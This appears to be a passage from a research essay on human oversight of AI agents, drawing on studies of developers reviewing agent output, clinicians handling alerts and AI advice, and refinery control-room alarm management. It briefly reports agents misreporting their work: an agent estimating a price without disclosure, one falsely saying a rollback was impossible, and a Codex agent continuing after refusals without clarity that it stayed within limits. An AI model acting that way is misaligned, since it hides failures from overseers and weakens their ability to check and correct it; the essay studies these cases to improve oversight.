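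Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably regard these as necessary adaptations to work that would otherwise take too long, but the experiments show that two of them can let mistakes through. In the Python study, every silent defect passed its tests, and participants fixed 39% of these defects. In the browser studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer commonly gave the excuse that the process looked reasonable. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying in a high-stakes setting, because people use it where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

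Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default; some chose more than one answer. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all alike.

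The survey's respondents were describing their own behavior, and they probably overstated how careful they are. Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused only about one in seven dangerous commands, although someone can read a command carefully and still miss the danger. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may also care more about the subject than most. Even so, 40.2% of respondents said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring, and 42.1% said they skipped or cut short their reading of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

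About three-quarters of participants (76.6%) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration effort, and it works when an agent asks to wipe a disk, as one interviewee's did. It works much less well when an agent estimates a price without saying so or forgets the refunds, because such steps don't look dangerous or surprising.

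Developers also could not always tell whether an agent had complied with a refusal. One developer turned down several of Codex's requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. It may have found a legitimate alternative, as OpenAI intends, but the developer did not know whether the new approach stayed within the limits they had just set.

### Aids with some evidence behind them

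In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted a permanent log of what the agent had done. A log is useful after an accident, when someone knows what to look for. The browser studies give little reason to think a longer record helps people notice a mistake in the first place, since participants already had more than they could read.

A visible sign of failure helps people notice mistakes much more. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, and in their earlier interviews, one person said that finding a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". Designers can create more of these signals by comparing the agent's report with the actual result. A simple program could have counted the items in the pizza cart and flagged that there were two, not three. A hospital's program could compare each new order with the signed prescription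 and show any mismatch in red. But people then assume that the work is correct when no failure is shown. One participant in the Python study assumed that the code was right because it had passed the checks, despite the warning that they were incomplete.

The evidence for having the agent state its assumptions is weaker. Participants in the browser studies liked seeing the assumptions, and two used them to find errors they might otherwise have missed. Stated assumptions suit problems like the aquarium's resident prices, where the agent makes a choice that only the user can correct. But the display that included them did not raise the catch rate in the third study, and the researchers had written the assumptions by hand. An agent that writes its own list could leave out the assumption that matters, and one or two participants suspected such omissions when the list was short.

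The case for targeted tests is stronger. In the 40 tasks where people checked a risk specific to the task, they went on to fix 26 defects, compared with two in the other 31 tasks. Better programmers probably think of better tests, so the gap overstates how much a test would help everyone else. Still, it suggests an easy improvement worth trying. Next to "all checks passed", the software could list the requirements that no check had covered, such as refunds, and invite the reviewer to try an example of each. The reviewer should choose the example, or at least understand it, because an agent that misread the requirement may write a test with the same misunderstanding.

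More time is associated with better results, but it is hard to say how much the extra time helps. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks where they found the problem and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference arises because participants who found a defect then had to repair the code and test it again. In the second browser study, participants judged most accurately with the display that also took them the longest, at nearly nine minutes a judgment.

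At 10.8 minutes per task, including repairs, careful review takes much longer than the 30 seconds assumed in the first section's arithmetic. One person could review five or six finished tasks an hour, while an agent that completed one every two minutes would produce 30. The reviewer would have to choose which tasks to examine carefully, and feeling confident about the others would be a poor reason to skip them.

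## Clinicians who check computer advice and alerts

Hospitals used software that warned and advised clinicians long before there were AI agents to supervise, so researchers know more about how clinicians check this software than about how people check agents. But clinicians do three different kinds of checking, and results from one do not transfer easily to another. They respond to alerts, which flag a possible problem with an order or a change in a patient's condition. They judge recommendations, which the software gives before they have reached their own conclusion. They also review finished work, such as a drafted note or treatment plan, which they can sign, edit or reject.

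Doctors override most drug-safety alerts and approve most AI-drafted plans. Both responses are usually right, because most alerts are unhelpful and most drafts are acceptable. Safety depends on how clinicians handle the helpful alerts and the unacceptable drafts, and an overall override or approval rate does not measure this.

### Most alerts need no action

When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's software may warn that it interacts with another drug, that the patient is allergic to it or that the dose looks wrong. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. The hospital later reviewed these alerts and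 judged 92% clinically insignificant, so it withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

Bedside monitors are even noisier. Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and can produce as many as 1,503, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) reports that 72% to 99% of monitor alarms needed no action in earlier observational studies, and up to 94% in more recent reviews.

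An alarm can be accurate and still need no response, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid, while *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that fewer than 23% call for an intervention. Drug alerts have the same problem. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, reviewers found that most of the alerts they examined were appropriate in content, but many did not matter for the patient concerned. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise accurate alerts even when most of them don't need the user's attention.

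### Why a good clinician might override 88% of alerts

Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an outside evaluation of the model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of those without, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis. For 1,000 patients, the results would be roughly:

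| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flags a smaller share of the patients without sepsis, but there are 14 times as many of them, so they account for most of the alerts. In general,

share of alerts that are correct = (*s* × *b*) ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of patients who have the condition, *s* the share of those patients the software flags, and *f* the share of all other patients it flags. Halving *f* here, from 17% to 8.5%, would raise the share of correct alerts from 12% to only about 22%.

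A perfect clinician would override 159 of the 181 alerts, or 88%. A clinician who responded to 22 alerts at random would have the same override rate but would reach only about three of the 22 patients whose alerts were correct. To tell them apart, a hospital has to know how often its staff override correct alerts. The model also would not alert either clinician to the other 44 patients with sepsis.

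### Habit or judgment?

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that overriding can become automatic, leading clinicians to dismiss the few alerts that could prevent harm. Some evidence suggests that clinicians are more selective than this. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes may slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Earlier use does not prove that a drug is safe, but it is at least a reason to override an alert, and clinicians who overrode by reflex would not show such a difference.

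Staff also seem to prioritize alarms by severity. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms at three Swedish hospitals. In the urban and academic departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to high-severity alarms by about a second, but fewer than five to slow the response to low-severity alarms by a second. This is encouraging, but confirming an alarm takes only the press of a button and does not prove that anyone looked at the patient. Prioritizing by severity also works only if the device assigns the right severity.

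An alert's design can matter as much as the attention of the person who receives it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription at one hospital.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
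| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The hospital presumably reserved the mandatory level for the most serious problems, so the firmness of the alert explains only part of the gap. The figures do not show how many of the stopped prescriptions were wrong. Still, reminders made up 42% of the alerts and about 1% of the stops. Before keeping reminders, a hospital should check whether the 517 prescriptions they stopped were dangerous enough to justify more than 50,000 messages that changed nothing.

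### What wrong advice does to experts

In a 2023 experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen themselves but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

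| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the computer's suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group still erred more than half the time, either by following the suggestion or by making a different mistake. When the suggestions were right, the groups performed almost the same. A hospital that reviewed only routine cases, in which the AI was usually correct, would therefore struggle to tell its best checkers from its worst. It would have to plant wrong suggestions, as some researchers on AI agents do.

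The sizes of these drops would probably be different in the clinic, because the ratings had no consequences and an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases would be far worse than the products hospitals use. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice when unsure.

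*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

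The physicians with unaltered advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. The 76.1% is an average over three cases with wrong advice and three with right advice. If both groups did equally well when the advice was right, the second group got about 62% of the cases with wrong advice right. That is a serious loss, but it also means that they often resisted or ignored the error.

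Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained physicians are still vulnerable but not whether training helps. It also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice was worse than none. Other research suggests it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached unaided.

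Software can also mislead clinicians when it flags nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen a set of cases with many AI errors, but the readers seem to have treated an unmarked image as a sign that there was no cancer. Escalation rules for agents create the same risk, because a supervisor who sees only the escalated actions may assume that the rest have been checked.

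A follow-up trial found a way to reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, plus an accuracy score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both derived from the judgments of three language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

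The trial tested the general figure and the case-by-case warning together, so it does not show which one helped. The warning seems more likely to have helped, since physicians could use it to decide where to spend their effort. The warning may work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because models from different companies can make the same error, and none of them would flag it.

### Why mammography and colonoscopy went better

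In routine care, where no errors are planted, AI often makes clinicians better at finding disease. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two people read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The AI-supported group also had slightly fewer cancers diagnosed between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), so the readers do not appear to have saved time by missing more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marks possible growths on the live image raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

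These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice. If a clinician rates a share *R* of cases correctly when the advice is right, a share *W* when it is wrong, and the advice is wrong in a share *e* of cases, then

accuracy with advice = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*

Suppose that a radiologist working alone would rate 75% of mammograms correctly. Given the scores of Dratsch's very experienced group, the advice improves accuracy if it is wrong in fewer than about one case in five. Given the inexperienced group's scores, it must be wrong in fewer than about one in 13. An assistant can therefore improve average accuracy while making its users less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. A safety review should report both average accuracy and accuracy on those cases, particularly if the errors affect the sickest patients.

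Written diagnosis has gone less well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 for a set of complex cases. According to Sánchez, their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for physicians using only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is old now, but the gap shows that an assistant can be much better than its users without improving their work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a modest improvement in a later trial.

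Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how easily the clinician can check the output. A mark on a mammogram points to one spot, which the radiologist can look at. A paragraph arguing for a rare disease takes about as much work to check as to write. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the Python experiment, in which people found the hidden defect mostly when they tried a specific example that exposed it.

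### Errors that survive a clinician's edits

Reviewing a finished draft is in one respect harder than judging a suggestion, because nothing in the draft marks where judgment is needed. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 participants did not adequately address the errors. If that range applies to each error, 25% to 35% of physicians caught it, and about three in ten edited the faulty draft but left the error in. Even so, 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

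An edit is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the facts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. They may have caught every serious mistake, or they may have corrected only the tone and length.

Review works much better on some kinds of text, such as notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* (2026) cites research in which human review of these notes cut the figure for clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often produce sentences that make no sense, which alerts the reader. A language model's mistakes tend to read smoothly, so this result is a poor guide to how well clinicians check AI-written notes.

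Many hospitals now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that the clinician's review is a fragile safeguard for these drafts. The clinician may notice an invented symptom, but can catch a missing one only by remembering that the patient mentioned it. This is harder if the review waits until the end of the day, when the clinician may have had several similar consultations since. The draft can also turn a tentative remark into a decision, so that "we might stop the blood thinner" becomes "stop the blood thinner". A colleague who reads the note later cannot know what the doctor actually said.

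Preston and colleagues also point out that hospitals buy this software to save time, which puts pressure on staff to check quickly. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. A hospital that expects to save that time has to decide which notes doctors can check less carefully, or the doctors will decide for themselves.

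### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a fuller system of review. Google's AI system g-AMIE interviewed, by text, actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It could take a history but not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice, and a separate model checked each reply for either. After the interview, g-AMIE wrote a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. Before the patient saw this advice, a physician read the transcript, edited the note and message, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

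For comparison, early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the AI's job under the same rules. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. They had supervised other clinicians before, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome.

The overseers approved the AI's message, often after editing it, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3%). The AI's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, well above the rate for either human group. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

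The edits did much less to improve the diagnoses. Independent physicians compared the diagnoses before and after review and found that editing had improved the AI's diagnoses in four scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in the other 43. The same overseers improved the diagnoses in 20% of the scenarios that early-career physicians had handled, so they could help when the original work was weaker. The independent physicians also rated the overseers' decisions on the AI's cases as appropriate only half the time. When they disagreed with a decision, it was usually because they thought the notes needed different edits.

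Some of this may be disagreement between experts. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that overseers edited with billing or the patient's understanding in mind, while the independent physicians judged the result by other standards. The overseers also consistently corrected details that the AI had invented, and often added an urgent referral or a missing test. The study included no planted errors, so it does not measure what share of errors the overseers caught. The patients were actors, and the overseers could not ask them questions, though several said they wanted to.

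Neither the 93.3% approval rate nor the 91% agreement rate in Utah measures how carefully reviewers checked the AI's work. If the AI is the better diagnostician, a physician's second opinion may make the diagnosis worse. The study suggests that the physician can do more good by comparing the note with the transcript, deciding whether the case is urgent and contacting the patient. In interviews, the overseers described the review as mentally demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long, so a narrower job might also be easier to do well.

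### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work, or at least recognise when someone has done it badly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) raised the possibility that regular use of AI weakens this ability. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

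Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, since the plausible range is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or other conditions at the centres may have differed between the two periods. Once the software was available, the patients examined without it may also not have been typical. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

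Even if the software caused the decline, three months of data cannot show whether it lasts. The data also don't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive when the software was off. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. In the meantime, a department can have its doctors do some procedures unaided and track the results, so that it learns before an outage whether they can manage without the software.

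### When the software has already acted

Almost none of this research involved software that acts on its own. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in late 2025, found that healthcare products sold as agents worked under near-total human oversight. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026), the 25 German physicians and nurses interviewed expected agents to relieve them of routine administration but to add monitoring, verification and exception handling. These expectations match what developers who already use agents report.

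Mistakes can do more harm when software writes to the patient's record. Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product, listens to a consultation and uses a limited set of commands to make structured updates to the chart. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) quotes a clinician who found that Hyperscribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. Such a mistake in free text has no effect until someone reads it, but in a structured entry it can set off alerts or change what another program recommends.

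Over three months, error reports fell from 79% to 30% of the feedback on Hyperscribe. Shah and colleagues, some of whom work for Canvas, credit their engineering fixes. This is plausible because complaints about particular faults dropped after the company addressed them. But less careful checking could also explain part of the drop, as it could for the falling number of interventions at Anthropic.

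An agent's supervisor also needs to know what the agent has already done, which a doctor answering a drug alert usually doesn't. Suppose the hospital's agent is correcting the blood-thinner order from 10 mg to 5 mg and asks the pharmacist to approve the new order. An ordinary dose alert would check whether 5 mg is safe, and it is. The pharmacist also has to know whether the agent has cancelled the old order. Approving the new order while the old one is still active could leave the patient with 15 mg a day, and refusing it after the old one has been cancelled could leave the patient with no blood thinner.

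The pharmacist also needs to know what the agent will do next. It may be about to tell the ward that the correction is complete, or to cancel a blood test as unnecessary. The pharmacist must also know what can still be reversed. If the nurse gave the 10 mg dose an hour ago, someone has to decide whether the patient needs monitoring.

The approval screen should therefore pull the status of orders and the record of administered doses directly from the hospital's systems, not from the agent's report. Some checks need no human judgment. The hospital could block a second active order for the same blood thinner unless a pharmacist overrides the block, just as mandatory alerts stop a prescription. To check the dose, the screen could show the doctor's note beside the new order so that the approver can confirm whether they match, a task closer to inspecting a marked spot on a mammogram than to judging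 an essay.

Omissions need a different aid because they give the pharmacist no request to refuse. If the agent fails to arrange a required blood test after the change, for example, nothing reaches the pharmacist for review. The hospital could list the steps that every blood-thinner change requires and fill in the list from the record, so that the missing test appears as an empty line.

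## Control rooms: too many alarms and too little practice

Operators of refineries and power stations supervise equipment that keeps running while they think, whereas a pharmacist who doubts an agent's order can usually leave it unsigned while they check the chart. Engineers have studied the operator's job for decades, partly because of accidents in which operators had plenty of information but could not use it.

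### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed more than four hours of trouble. At about nine in the morning, a thunderstorm started a fire in one unit and disturbed the power supply to others. Staff shut down much of the refinery but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. This unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products, which a series of columns then separates.

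A valve that should have let liquid out of one column had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. The column filled, its pressure rose, and its relief valves opened into the flare system, which burns off surplus gas. A drum in that system catches liquid before it reaches the flare. The refinery had earlier changed how pumps emptied this drum without assessing the consequences, and the change had reduced the pumps' capacity. The drum overfilled, liquid surged into a corroded outlet pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded at 13:23. Nobody died, but 26 people had minor injuries and the damage came to about £48 million.

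The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the explosion. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the false valve reading, poor maintenance and the unassessed modification among the causes. It also criticises the control room screens, which showed each part of the unit separately and gave no overview of the process. A display that compared the liquid entering the column with the liquid leaving it would have pointed to the blockage, even with the valve marked open. The operators depended on a faulty system for information about its own fault, as Lemkin did when his agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible.

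In roughly the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, work out what it meant and act on it. At the 30 seconds per check assumed in the first section, the alarms would have kept both operators busy for 69 minutes.

The flood of alarms made a good response almost impossible, but it came at the end of a long morning. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator with few alarms on the screen might have decided to shut it down at eleven o'clock, but by 13:20 that decision would have been difficult with any alarm system.

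### Limits on how many alarms an operator gets

After the explosion, HSE commissioned research on alarms across the industry, and in 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published a guide known as EEMUA 191. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in June 2009 and built on that guide, according to Siemens (2010). The British guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024).

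The most useful change may be the definition of an alarm. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), combines the two documents and describes an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that requires no action belongs in a log. Many of an agent's approval requests would fail this test, because the only action they require is clicking "yes".

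The documents also set targets for the number of alarms. Emerson sells control systems, and its *Alarm management by numbers* gives typical targets for one operator.

| Measure | Target | Take action above |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | 18 |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | 5% |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | 5% |

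A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven were together getting 250 alarms in ten minutes, which put each of them at 12 times the flood threshold. Yet a single operator could have received all 275 alarms and stayed within the daily target of 288, if no others had arrived that day. An organisation that tracks only the average number of approvals per reviewer could miss a dangerous hour in the same way.

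The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and a related international standard all give twelve alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, and that the targets are based largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write them. For normal operation, EEMUA recommends half that maximum, or less than one alarm every ten minutes.

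By comparison, the agent in the first section sent its supervisor 50 requests an hour, and a developer using Codex without Auto-review might get 72. An alarm usually takes longer to deal with than a request, because the operator must find a fault in a running plant, so 12 an hour is not the right limit for approvals. Still, an industry with long experience of this work allows five minutes per alarm, while the designers of coding agents have often assumed that a few seconds per request is enough.

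### Ranking alarms and hiding the useless ones

Engineers usually rank an alarm by how bad the consequences would be if nobody responded and how long the operator has to prevent them. The guidelines suggest making only about 5% of alarms high priority, about 15% medium and the rest low. Plants find this hard. Guy analysed alarm data from one company's sites for a student dissertation and found that high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended share. With a limit of 5%, that would be more than a quarter of all alarms. This is probably because engineers may have to defend a low-priority rating after an accident but are not blamed for adding one more high-priority alarm.

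Suppression removes alarms that would give the operator no useful information. If staff stop a pump on purpose, the low-flow alarm downstream is useless, and the software can hide it for as long as the pump is off. An operator can also hide, or "shelve," a nuisance alarm for a fixed time. A short delay or a wider margin stops an alarm from sounding repeatedly when a reading hovers around its limit.

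These methods can cut the alarm load considerably. In another student dissertation, Snelgar identified the worst alarms over six months at a site that had never managed its alarms, and estimated that fixing them could reduce the alarm rate by 40%. But automatic suppression depends on the control system having correct data about the plant. At Milford Haven, a rule that hid an alarm whenever the outlet valve was open would have hidden it while the valve was shut, because the system registered the valve as open.

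Evidence on how many plants meet the targets is old and patchy. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports on 37 operator consoles, mainly to test whether EEMUA's recommended alarm rate for normal operation was realistic. About a third of the consoles achieved that rate, and roughly another quarter stayed at a "manageable" one or two alarms per ten minutes, which leaves around four in ten above the manageable level in normal operation. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) still warned that meeting the guidelines might require cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that organisations struggled to do so without leaving operators less aware of the plant.

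### Bainbridge's argument

Automation also leaves operators with difficult tasks, and fewer alarms would not solve that problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied how people control industrial processes, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a decade before Milford Haven. She argued that designers automate a plant because they consider the operator slow and unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include taking over when something has gone badly wrong, which is harder than the routine work the machine now does.

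The operator also gets less practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. An operator who has spent a year only watching the controls may have become a novice again. When they take over during a fault, they can't easily tell whether the plant is responding strangely because of the fault or because of their own clumsy adjustments.

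Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now, not just how it works in general. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. When an automatic system fails without warning, operators don't have that time. A developer who gets a message from Codex's Auto-review about once every three hours has the same disadvantage.

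The part of Bainbridge's argument that applies most directly to agents is about monitoring. If a company has installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and has no good basis for doing so when human judgment was inadequate in the first place. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Her alternative is to slow the computer down and make it use methods the operator can follow, even if they are less efficient.

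Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A controller may open a valve a little further each hour to make up for a leak, so the level looks normal until the valve can open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The browser agent that could not find the aquarium's youth price hid its failure by estimating one without saying so.

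She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that would be too dangerous. Since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, the training should teach general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures cannot cover such faults either, yet companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to improvise when the instructions do not apply. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators learn the least from ordinary work.

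Bainbridge also warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue, as advised, carries a similar risk. Telling reviewers afterward which requests were planted reduces that risk, because they can then judge the agent by its real mistakes.

Her paper argues from scattered studies and does not measure how often operators fail. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that the problems she described remained even though computers had become faster and more reliable. Modern agents offer one remedy she did not have, because they can brief the person who takes over in plain language. But the brief is only as good as the agent's understanding of what went wrong, which may be poor if the agent caused the problem.

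### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge based the claim that people cannot watch for long on experiments by Norman Mackworth, who studied why wartime radar operators missed faint signals. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They caught about 84% in the first half hour and about 74% in the second, and their performance declined only slightly after that.

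Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Mackworth's results were less dramatic: his volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers caught of dangerous commands. But the volunteers had only one kind of signal to look for and knew exactly what it looked like. Their decline of ten percentage points would also matter a great deal in a plant that a single miss can destroy.

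Later researchers questioned how far such results apply outside the laboratory, since a volunteer has little reason to care about a pointer on a dial. They also disputed that boredom explains the decline. Watching closely for something rare is tiring, and people in these experiments tend to report strain. Volunteers monitoring a partly automated car in a simulator also got worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive, and reported high workload and stress. If effort causes the decline, a more interesting screen won't fix it, though shorter shifts might.

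In a different experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers other work to do while they supervised an automatic system. The volunteers steered a simple flight simulator and managed its fuel while the system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in whenever it missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of its misses, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%. When volunteers only had to watch the gauges, they caught the misses very efficiently in both conditions.

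Parasuraman and colleagues called the effect complacency. Their findings suggest that, at least over short sessions, having other work to do impairs monitoring more than the act of watching does, which is a concern for anyone who supervises an agent alongside other tasks. The findings also suggest that people monitor automation less closely when it performs steadily. An operator could counter this by warning supervisors whenever a new model, task or data source makes the agent's past record a poor guide.

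Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency. A person watching several instruments has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to look less often at the one that rarely fails. Even someone who divided their attention perfectly would then miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have looked and find that they looked less. This is a fair objection to blaming operators, but it does not solve the designer's problem, because a fault does just as much harm when a sensible operator misses it.

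### Protection that works without the operator

Process plants have equipment that automatically stops a dangerous process. The international standard IEC 61511 sets out how to design and maintain these safety instrumented systems, which are separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day.

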